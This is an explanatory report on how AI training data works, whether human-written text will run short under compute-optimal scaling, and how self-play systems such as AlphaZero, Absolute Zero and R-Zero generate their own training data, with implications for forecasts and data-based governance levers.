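# Which AI forecasts and governance levers depend on scarce human data

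## What training data does, and when it limits progress

Training data is the material from which a machine-learning model learns. Most of the training data for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, began as text that people wrote for each other, such as web pages, books, encyclopedia articles and computer code. Developers also commission people to produce exercises, worked solutions and ratings of a model's answers. Both kinds count as human data. Synthetic data is training data that an AI model produced. It is self-generated if that model is the one being trained or an earlier version of it.

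*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated) estimates that the text datasets used to train notable language models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. Many forecasts of AI progress, and many proposals for governing AI through its training data, date from those years and assume that developers will keep needing more data. Whether these forecasts and proposals still hold depends on what data each stage of training uses and what happens when there is too little of it.

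### The stages of training

Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are mostly whole common words and fragments of rarer ones. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a Leiden University textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a sentence about Leiden in summer, in which a typical tokenizer keeps the ordinary words whole and splits the city's name in two. In English, a token averages about 0.8 of a word, so a trillion tokens is roughly 800 billion words.

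Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The model reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct token slightly more likely. Researchers call the average error the loss. Because the text supplies the correct answer, nobody has to label the data, and developers can use billions of web pages after removing menus, duplicates and junk. The result is a general model of language that is good at continuing text but not yet very good at following instructions.

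Post-training turns that model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on demonstrations, or example requests paired with good responses. In preference tuning, people compare the model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the first to give answers that the second rates highly. Developers increasingly use an AI model instead of people to judge the answers.

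In reinforcement learning (RL), which preference tuning often uses, the model learns from data produced during training rather than from a fixed dataset. The model tries a task and receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Someone still has to provide the task and a way to score it, but doesn't have to write a good answer. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, judging an output is typically easier than producing one.

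For some tasks, a program called a verifier can judge a model's answers. Given a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model writes a batch of solutions, the verifier marks each one right or wrong, and the training program makes the correct ones more likely next time. For code, the verifier can be a set of tests that the code must pass. Developers combine tasks, tools and scoring rules into RL environments for training models. Essays and business advice have no such verifier, so people, or a model that imitates their judgements, must score them.

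Pretraining uses trillions of tokens of human data that people had already produced for other purposes. Post-training uses far less data, but people usually have to create it specifically for training.

### Two rules that tie data to compute

For pretraining, researchers can estimate how much text a developer needs. The calculation starts from compute, the total amount of arithmetic in a training run, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Write C for compute, N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens the model processes. Then

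C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token. About two occur when the model makes its prediction, and about four when the training program works out the correction.

With the same compute budget, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find the best split. In one of their three methods, they fixed the compute budget and varied the model size. Loss was high for the smallest models, which had too little capacity, and for the largest, which used up the budget before training on enough text. The size with the lowest loss was the best for that budget. As budgets increased, the best model size and the best number of tokens grew at about the same rate, so the compute-optimal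 ratio stayed at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" then tested its prediction at full scale with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

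Putting the two rules together gives the data requirement for any budget. If D = 20N, then N = D/20, and substituting this into the first rule gives

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 6D²/20

D = √(20C/6)

Data needs grow with the square root of compute. A hundred times the compute calls for ten times the text.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest training run on record, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Multiplying that by 20/6 and taking the square root gives about 4.1 × 10¹³, or 41 trillion tokens, which is some 33 trillion English words. Dividing the token count by 20 gives a model of about 2 trillion parameters. These figures describe an ideal pretraining run on that budget and are not an estimate of what xAI did. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Under the rule,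 text requirements grow with the square root of compute, so they should rise about 2.2-fold a year, close to the 2.4-fold growth that Villalobos and colleagues found in the datasets themselves.

The square root matters most in the formula because it determines how fast demand for text rises with compute. Before 2022 the field relied on an estimate by Kaplan and colleagues that ten times the compute required only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues' result raised that to about 3.2 times, and much of the concern about running out of text rests on this correction. It has held up fairly well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%. They reran the analysis under each reading and got a ratio near 20 tokens per parameter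 every time. The ratio began to drift with compute only when they deliberately introduced systematic errors. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives the same square-root growth by a different method.

The ratio of 20 is less certain. In *Neural Scaling Universality*'s derivation, the best ratio depends on the model's architecture and the data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes a finding that better data lowers the best ratio.

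Developers have mostly trained on well over 20 tokens per parameter. A smaller model costs less to run, so it can be worth using extra text and compute to train it. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. The largest models exceed the ratio by less. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* lists Llama 3.1-405B at 15.6 trillion tokens, while a ratio of 20 would give about 11 trillion for the same compute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that among models whose parameters anyone can download, the ratio of training data to active parameters (those the model uses for any one token) has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

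If overtraining of this sort raises the ratio of tokens to parameters fivefold at a fixed compute budget, the text needed grows only by a factor of √5, because the model also shrinks. The run in the example would then need about 91 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion. D counts tokens processed, so a page used four times counts four times, and the stock of distinct text can be smaller than D.

### When a shortage sets the pace

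A bottleneck is the input whose shortage sets the pace. More of it would speed progress up, and more of anything else would do little. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results shows how text can come to play this part:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never wholly predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens grows. With the fitted constants that van Duijn and colleagues reproduce, the second term is about 0.08 and the third about 0.16 for a model of Chinchilla's size and training. If the supply of text had stopped at the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla, a model ten times larger would need ten times the compute and would lower the second term to about 0.04, but the third would stay at about 0.16 however large the model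 became. The constants belong to one family of models and one collection of text, but with any positive constants and a fixed amount of data, each further increase in compute reduces the loss by less.

A data shortage can slow progress without being a bottleneck in this sense. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research group Forethought, gives 2025 as an example. Progress was slower than it would have been with more high-quality internet text, but the overall pace kept up because developers had found new techniques such as reinforcement learning. Text could also stop being the bottleneck without any new source of data if the supply of chips stopped growing.

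"Not enough data" also covers several different problems, which Forethought separates into quantity, quality and coverage.

Developers face a shortage of quantity when they need more of a kind of data they already have. More articles like those on Wikipedia, or more coding exercises at the current level of difficulty, would relieve it. The two compute rules cover only this kind of shortage.

A shortage of quality means that the data covers the right skills but at too low a standard. For example, a collection may hold thousands of solutions to hard mathematics problems, many of them careless or missing steps. Careful solutions by experts would help, and filtering out the worst material can help too. Token counts do not capture these differences in quality. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that two collections of the same size can differ in redundancy, diversity, noise and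 relevance, and argues that better data may partly substitute for compute. Quality is hard to measure without training on the data, because the working definition used by Villalobos and colleagues counts one dataset as better than another if training on it gives better results at a similar size.

Coverage problems arise when skills or knowledge are missing from the data altogether. Forethought gives the example of operating machines in a factory. A less obvious example is a dataset with many finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst builds one. Adding another ten thousand finished spreadsheets would increase the quantity of data without filling this gap.

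A model that can rewrite encyclopedia articles in many different ways might remedy a shortage in the amount of training data, but that would be weak evidence that it can supply data on a skill nobody has written down.

### What it would mean for human data to stop being a bottleneck

The claim that human data no longer limits AI can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

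1. Human text no longer limits how much pretraining developers can do. Synthetic text could bring this about, and so could methods that learn more from each token. Developers might still use all the human text they can find.
2. Human-made tasks and demonstrations no longer limit post-training. Here the supply in question is expert work: exercises, worked examples, scoring rules and judgements. Developers could have ample text and still wait for specialists to build the next set of RL environments.
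3. No human data is needed even as a starting point. A model would have to reach a useful level without human text in pretraining and without human examples or judgements afterwards.

The first two conditions can come true separately, although the stages affect each other. Van Duijn and colleagues report research in which fine-tuned models gained more from a larger pretrained model than from extra fine-tuning examples, so a limit on pretraining can also limit later stages. The third condition is much stronger, and if it were true, the other two would be as well. Games come closest to meeting it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, though people still wrote the rules and decided what counted as winning. Language models are further from meeting it. Forethought notes that with current methods, purely synthetic training data often does worse than a mixture that includes some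 human data.

A forecast or policy lever that "relies on human data" may depend on the data being scarce or only on developers using it. A two-step test can distinguish these cases. The first step is to suppose that developers could easily get as much human data as they wanted. If the forecast or lever would then fail, it depends on scarcity. If not, the second step is to suppose that developers used no human data at all. If it would fail then, it depends on use. Otherwise, it depends on neither.

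The prediction that progress will slow once developers have trained on all public text would fail if human text were not scarce. A rule that developers must disclose whose writing they trained on would still work in that case, but there would be nothing to disclose if they trained on no human writing at all. A forecast of how many AI chips factories can make next year doesn't depend on either condition.

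Some cases depend on scarcity only in part. If a law requires developers to pay for the books they train on, the duty to pay depends on use, but the price authors can ask for depends partly on how badly developers need more books. For anything that depends on scarcity, it also matters which data is scarce. Leverage that comes from a shortage of web text would weaken under the first condition even if expert demonstrations stayed expensive, and the second condition would not affect it.

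Levers that depend on developers using human data are more durable. They would still work under the first two conditions, because developers would still be training on human data. They might even work under the third, because a company that no longer needed human text could keep training on files it already had, and the disclosure rule would still apply.

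## The case that human text will run short

The argument that developers will run out of text is that people add to the public internet slowly, while developers have more than doubled the size of their largest datasets each year. If both trends continue, the largest datasets will be as big as the entire stock of text. Even a large error in estimating the stock would change the date by only a few years.

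Villalobos and colleagues have made the most detailed case that human text will run short. They released a first version of their study in late 2022 and a very different one in June 2024. The two versions give different dates for when the text will run short, and news articles still mix them up.

### The 2022 version

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues estimated the total stock of digital text that people had produced and the much smaller stock of high-quality text. They counted a source as high-quality if its contents had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review for scientific papers or review by other editors for Wikipedia articles.

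They estimated the high-quality stock by first adding up the words in scientific papers, digitised books and public code. Up to 170 million papers at about 6,000 words each, for example, come to roughly a trillion words. They then assumed that these sources make up 30 to 50% of a good training dataset, as in the datasets of the time, and scaled up to a total of 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 trillion to 17 trillion. The largest dataset then in use already held 2 trillion. Extrapolating from past dataset sizes gave a median exhaustion date of mid-2024, and extrapolating from compute gave early 2024.

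The estimate for all text ranged much more widely, from about 70 trillion to 70 quadrillion words, and its two median dates were 2032 and 2040. The alarming date therefore applied only to high-quality text and depended on what counted as high quality.

In *Will we run out of ML data?*, the post that introduced the study, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) called their assumptions "unrealistic" because they assumed that trends in data use would continue and that nobody would find major ways to learn more from less data. They also polled members of Epoch AI's team, who on average gave a 20% chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

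### The 2024 model, step by step

In the revision, Villalobos and colleagues replaced the two stocks with a single effective stock, which is the public web text available for training after removing low-quality text and allowing for repeated use.

They first estimated the number of web pages in Google's index from search results. They took 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web pages, searched for each one and noted how many results Google reported. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. That was their median estimate, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The method is rough because, for the same search, the result counts that Google supplies to software are about twice those on its website, and the estimate uses the higher ones.

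The next step turns pages into tokens. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues drew each input from a range instead of fixing it at its middle value, and the median of their simulations was somewhat higher, at 510 trillion tokens. Most of the uncertainty comes from the page count, whose range alone would put the estimate anywhere between 175 trillion and 2.1 quadrillion tokens.

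In the model, only 10 to 40% of this text is usable for training, which reduces the 510 trillion tokens to between 51 trillion and 204 trillion.

Developers can offset some of this reduction by training a model on the same text several times. Each further pass teaches the model less, so Villalobos and colleagues cap the gain at five times the original amount.

The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Simple arithmetic gives roughly the same figure. A fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion, and repetition triples that to 300 trillion.

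On the demand side there are two projections. One extends the historical growth in dataset size, 2.4-fold a year. Meta trained Llama 3, which it released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. A dataset of 300 trillion is 20 times larger, and at 2.4-fold a year that takes about three and a half years, which leads to late 2027. The other projection starts from expected growth in compute and works out how much text a compute-optimal run would need. By this route, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which Villalobos and colleagues expected a developer to reach in 2028. (The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 2.7 × 10²⁸, roughly half as much.)

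Combining the two projections gives a median date of 2028 and an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. This is the year in which a single training dataset would be as large as the whole effective stock. Developers could keep using all of that text afterwards, but they would have no more of it to add.

All this assumes compute-optimal training, but developers often use more text than that. Villalobos and colleagues built a simple model of a developer's costs and revenue. Depending on how customers respond to price and quality, the most profitable number of tokens per parameter ranged from close to the compute-optimal number to about 100 times as many. At five times the compute-optimal number, developers would use the full stock of text by 2027, and at 100 times, by 2025. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on about 11 times the compute-optimal number.

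The shifts are modest because raising the ratio 100-fold at a fixed compute budget requires only ten times as much text, which is about three years' growth in demand.

### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Text counted | High-quality text only | Public web text, adjusted for quality and repetition |
| Size of the stock | About 11 trillion tokens (9 trillion words) | About 300 trillion tokens |
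| Growth in dataset size | About 1.7-fold a year | About 2.4-fold a year |
| Median date of full use | 2024 | 2028 |
| Range | 2023 to 2025 (90%) | 2026 to 2032 (80%) |

Villalobos and colleagues attribute most of the change in their estimate of the stock to two findings. In 2022 they had assumed that a good dataset needed a large share of books, papers and other curated text. In 2023 Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold because web pages are so plentiful. The same year, Muennighoff and colleagues found that models could train on the same text several times without much loss, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

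Faster growth in demand partly offset the effect of the larger stock. A stock 27 times larger would have added more than six years at the 2022 version's growth rate of 1.7-fold a year, but it adds less than four years at 2.4-fold a year.

Sceptics can point out that the projected date moved four years later in less than two years because researchers had learned to make better use of existing text, not because anyone had found more. Another technique could move it again. But it may be hard to get similar gains again from filtering and repetition. Developers who already accept every usable page cannot gain by accepting more, and training on the same page again stops helping after a few passes.

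### Why more text would buy little time

The strongest part of the argument is that finding more text would not delay a shortage for long. When demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock ten times larger lasts only 2.6 years longer.

Private text is the most obvious additional source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion tokens, and messaging apps about as much again. They got the first figure by estimating the text on individual platforms and scaling up by each platform's share of web traffic, so it is accurate only to within a factor of ten. Adding both to a high estimate of the indexed web brings the raw total to 3 quadrillion tokens and delays the shortage by about a year and a half. They doubt that developers could use much of the private text, because training on private messages would be a grave breach of privacy, much of the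 writing is poor, and rival companies each hold a part.

Pictures and video would not change the date much either, if an image or a second of video is about as useful for training as 30 tokens of text. On that assumption, ten years of the world's photographs are equivalent to a few hundred trillion tokens, and the stock of online video to about a quadrillion. The 30-token figure is a guess, however, and people could record far more video if they had a reason to.

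The web doesn't seem to be growing fast enough to help, either. Over the past decade, estimates of the size of Google's index have fluctuated around a stable average. Villalobos and colleagues offer several explanations. Old pages may vanish about as fast as new ones appear, since most studies find that 2% to 16% of links break each year. Google may also be holding its index to a fixed size, or the estimates may miss growth outside the West.

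On some websites, people are writing less. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 questions a month on the help site Stack Overflow. That number fell below 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared because programmers now ask AI instead, according to *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. Some sites have also begun to block the crawlers that collect text for training.

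Text in particular languages can run short before the worldwide total does. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up just 1.3% of web content, and the Chinese government has a 2028 plan to build national datasets for AI. If the same share held for the indexed web, the raw stock of Chinese text would be under 7 trillion tokens, less than half of what Meta used for Llama 3. Estimates of each language's share of the web vary widely, though (from 20% to almost 60% for English), and a model can learn much of what it needs from text in other languages.

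Developers are still looking for good text. AI companies have been buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies, and booksellers' sales rose fivefold within months, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 article in the Chinese business press. The purchases show that developers want more books than they had, but not that a lack of books is holding them back.

Even on this view, progress would continue past the exhaustion date. A developer could keep building larger models on the same 300 trillion tokens. Using the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve models as much as a further hundredfold increase in compute would with unlimited text, but would require 100 to 1,000 times more compute. Progress would slow each year and level off after three to six years.

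### What the authors concluded, and what others made of it

Villalobos and colleagues expected training on public human text alone to become unsustainable within a decade, but they did not conclude that AI progress would stall. They thought developers would probably overcome the shortage by then with synthetic data, other kinds of data and better use of each token. Part of their reasoning was that AI companies were spending far more on compute than on data and would shift spending towards data as it became scarce.

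The paper also gives some evidence that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been falling about 2.5-fold a year. Part of that gain came from better use of data, and if that part is large enough, it could make up for the lack of new text. But nobody had measured it, and the paper describes its arguments about alternative data sources as mostly qualitative. In 2024, the view that developers could get around the shortage was therefore largely an informed expectation, unlike the forecast of the shortage itself, which came from a quantitative model.

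Press accounts often left the optimistic half out of the parts that most people read. PBS ran O'Brien's (2024) Associated Press story, *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*, on its website under a headline that gave only the earliest date, 2026. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the study's authors, encouraged the pessimistic reading. In Fortune's (2024) version of the story, Besiroglu compared the search for text to a "literal gold rush" that uses up a finite resource, and warned that AI might struggle to keep up its pace once the text ran out.

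Publications have continued to repeat these dates. In August 2026 爱范儿 gave the range of 2026 to 2032 and added that high-quality text might run out as early as 2026, apparently combining the 2024 forecast with the earlier forecast for high-quality text that it had replaced. The range was already almost two years old in April 2026, when an article in The Living Library, a publication of the research centre GovLab, repeated it from Stanford University's latest AI Index and warned of a "structural ceiling" on AI capability.

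Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of this view in a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. He said that pretraining "as we know it" would end because compute keeps growing while "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said "we've hit peak data and there'll be no more" (CEOInterviews transcript, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*).

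This is a bolder claim than the one in the study. A dataset the size of Llama 3's was only a twentieth of the effective stock by Villalobos and colleagues' figures. Sutskever may have been counting only higher-quality text, or only text that a laboratory could realistically obtain, but he gave no estimate that anyone could check. His prediction was also about only one method of training. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports that he expected AI agents and synthetic data to come next.

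Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took the risk of a data shortage seriously but did not expect one to stall scaling. Villalobos and colleagues cite his estimate of a 10% chance that it would, from a July 2023 episode of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety* (2023). The following month he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, looked at naively, the field was "not that far from running out of data". But he guessed that data "will not be a blocker", according to the transcript of Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. He said that the world had many other sources of data and that developers had many ways to generate more.

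## The case that models can make their own training data

A shortage of text matters most if models can learn only from what people have written. Some researchers think a model can instead produce much of its own data by attempting tasks and learning from the results. On this view, a model needs human text only to get started, if at all, and its later progress depends on how much it can practice.

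### Games learned from the rules alone

The precedent comes from board games. DeepMind's original AlphaGo first trained on records of Go games played by strong human players. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. DeepMind gave it the rules, and it trained by playing against itself, starting with random moves. AlphaZero then used the same method for chess, shogi and Go.

Each game produced two kinds of training data. Before every move, the program searched through possible continuations, which usually led to a better move than its neural network would have picked alone. At the end of the game, the rules determined the winner. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the moves the search had favoured and the final result. The improved network made the next search better, so the next games provided better training data.

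AlphaZero found new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go, and it kept improving with larger networks, more games and more thinking time, according to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They concede that the method did not carry over from games, which have exact goals, to open-ended real-world problems.

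Games suit self-play unusually well. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) point out that a game's rules fix the legal moves and the objective, so a program can stay a challenging opponent only by playing better. Questions written in ordinary language have no such rules, so a model can learn to write questions that confuse another model but aren't hard in any useful way.

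### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton's April 2025 essay divides the recent history of AI into eras of simulation, human data and experience. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* gives AlphaGo as the typical system of the simulation era, and dates the human data era from GPT-3 and the era of experience from 2024, with DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof.

Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model. They add that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no measurements. Their second argument, which would hold even if text were unlimited, is that new theorems and scientific discoveries are by definition not in the existing record, so a model cannot find them by imitating that record.

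Human judgements set a similar limit. Experts rate a proposed experiment before anyone has carried it out, so a model trained on their ratings cannot learn strategies that the experts fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton would replace these ratings with "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened. A fitness assistant, for example, could learn from changes in a user's heart rate, sleep and activity. The user would still choose the goal and say whether the results were satisfactory, so a small amount of human data would guide much of the learning.

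AlphaProof is their best example. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. Working with a program that checks proofs, it then generated another hundred million, about a thousand for each human proof, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows that a model can greatly expand a human starting set when a machine can check every step, although AlphaProof still needed that set.

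Both men have since founded companies. Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London, as Fortune (2026) reported in January. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin describe the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining. By September the company was valued at $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

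Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company, Keen, to found Oak Lab, which aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Sutton and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, reject part of other researchers' case for self-generated data. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". They think the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from the world itself.

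### How a language model sets its own exercises

Most research on language models follows a less radical plan, keeping the pretrained model but replacing the human-made tasks used to train it afterwards. In the best-known version, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes programming exercises as the proposer and attempts them as the solver.

Each exercise consists of a short program, an input and the program's output for that input. For example, the proposer might supply a program that removes repeated letters from a word, along with the input "banana". Python runs the program and returns "ban". The solver then sees some of these parts and has to work out the rest.

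- In deduction, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it. Any input that works counts, so "bann" would do.
- In induction, it sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program. Python tests the program on further pairs that the solver has not seen.

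Before an exercise reaches the solver, Python checks that the program runs without errors, uses no software packages from a list of risky ones and gives the same output twice. The proposer also sees a few earlier exercises and an instruction to write something different. Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single example, a program that returns its input, and report that the model could have started without it.

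The proposer earns a reward for exercises that the solver can learn from. The solver attempts each exercise several times. If r̄ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward is

r(propose) = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1

r(propose) = 1 − r̄ otherwise

If two of eight attempts succeed, r̄ is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. The reward is zero for an exercise that the solver always or never gets right, because it gives the solver no successes to compare with failures. The reward is highest for the hardest exercise that the solver can still do occasionally, although Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favouring moderate difficulty. One success in eight gives a reward of 0.875, while four give only 0.5.

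The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a badly formatted answer. The training program compares each reward with the average for the same role and type of exercise, then adjusts the model to make proposals and solutions with above-average rewards more likely. Both roles share one set of parameters, so every update changes both.

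### Scoring answers by agreement

Absolute Zero needs Python to check the answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), at Tencent's AI lab in Seattle and several universities, developed R-Zero, which needs no verifier. It starts with two copies of the same pretrained model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question several times, and R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct.

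Let p be the share of answers that match the most common one. The Challenger's basic reward is

r(uncertainty) = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

The reward peaks at 1 when half the answers agree and falls to 0 as agreement becomes complete or disappears. R-Zero then subtracts a penalty for repetition, though the total cannot fall below 0. A question in a cluster of near-duplicates that makes up a tenth of the batch loses 0.1. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), a later system built on R-Zero, uses the same formula for the agreement reward.

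Training alternates between the two copies. In each round, the Challenger first practises writing questions while the Solver stays fixed. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. R-Zero keeps the questions for which three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one, and trains the Solver to give that answer.

Because p measures agreement rather than correctness, R-Zero's reward depends on how the wrong answers are spread as well as how many answers are right. The table compares the basic rewards for a question on which two of eight answers are right.

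| The six wrong answers | Absolute Zero's reward | p in R-Zero | R-Zero's reward | Answer R-Zero treats as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 0.75 | 2/8 | 0.5 | The right one |
| Four the same, two others different | 0.75 | 4/8 | 1 | A wrong one |
| All the same | 0.75 | 6/8 | 0.5 | A wrong one |

With eight answers, R-Zero's filter would keep the question in all three cases. In two of them, R-Zero would train the Solver towards a wrong answer, and in one of those two the Challenger would get the highest possible reward. The method therefore relies on the Solver's most common answer usually being right. Huang and colleagues chose mathematics partly because its answers are short and objective, which makes matching answers easy to count.

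### What the two systems achieved

Zhao and colleagues applied their method to a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with extra pretraining on code. Its average score on nine coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 human-curated problems, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although all the exercises were about code. Models trained on human-curated coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

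The comparison with the best rival is less favourable when both start from the same model. The rival started from the general version of Qwen2.5, which lacked the extra code training. From that version, Absolute Zero gained 10.9 points in mathematics and 3.2 in coding, raising its overall average to 46.8. Several models trained on human mathematics problems scored higher than Absolute Zero in mathematics, where the best averaged 45.8. In these tests, training only on self-made exercises came close to matching training on human ones but did not clearly surpass it.

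Larger models gained more. The code-trained versions of Qwen2.5 improved by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Advocates of self-play find this encouraging because it suggests that better models make better use of the method. But even the largest of the three is far smaller than Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters.

R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B, a newer model with 4 billion parameters, from 42.6 to about 49 in three rounds. Scores on general reasoning tests rose too. The abstract of Huang and colleagues' paper gives that gain as 7.54 points, but its results show a rise from 26.3 to 31.2, or 4.8 points.

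A Solver also improved when it was trained on questions from a Challenger that had received no training. In mathematics, the improvement was about a third of that achieved with a trained Challenger for the 4-billion-parameter model, and about two thirds for an 8-billion-parameter model. Much of the benefit can therefore come from practising on almost any suitable questions the model writes, even if the Challenger hasn't learned to target the Solver's weak points.

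Other researchers have extended the loop to new kinds of task. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model writes code that draws pictures and then answers questions about them. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information and reports that they match or beat agents trained on human-curated questions. *LongZero* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning over long documents. For answers that no program can check, *J-Zero* (2026) adds a third model role, a judge, that trains alongside the other two.

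### Data that compute can buy

Exercises written by people take time and money to produce, and models may learn less from them as the models approach the writers' level. In a self-play loop, developers pay mainly for compute. Zhao and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of producing more data from human experts to the proposer and its environment. One round of R-Zero produces 80,000 answers to 8,000 new questions without anyone writing or marking them.

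If models can make their own training data, the supply could grow with compute, unlike the stock of human text. Generating a token takes only the prediction step, which uses about two operations per parameter, while training on that token takes about six. A model can therefore generate a dataset with about a third of the compute that a model of the same size needs to train on it. This fraction is the same at any scale, so a developer with more compute could generate all the extra text it wanted without using a larger share of its compute.

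Selection makes generated data more expensive. If a developer keeps only one token in ten, generating the dataset costs ten times as much as it would if every token were kept, and more than three times as much as training on it. That ratio stays constant as budgets grow, so selection raises the cost of data without limiting the supply. But the calculation doesn't account for how much a model learns from each token. If a model stops learning from self-generated tasks after a few rounds, generating more of them will not help.

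Ineffable Intelligence has made a large purchase of this kind. It chose Google Cloud to supply its computing and will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

It is easiest to turn compute into experience when the environment is a program, such as a game, a proof checker or Python. A model learning from the physical world has to wait for the world to respond. Silver and Sutton give the example of a new drug, which still needs trials that can't be finished overnight, and suggest that such delays may slow AI self-improvement.

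### What the systems still take from people

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines "zero data" narrowly, as starting from only a base model, meaning one fresh from pretraining. The Qwen models behind Absolute Zero and R-Zero had already been trained on trillions of tokens of text, much of it written by people. They could already write Python and English and do a good deal of mathematics before they generated any exercises.

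What a model learned in pretraining affects how much it can gain from self-play. The code-trained version of Qwen2.5 was 3.6 points behind the general version in mathematics before self-play and 0.7 points ahead afterwards. Both versions did the same self-play training, so the code-trained version probably gained more because its pretraining included additional code.

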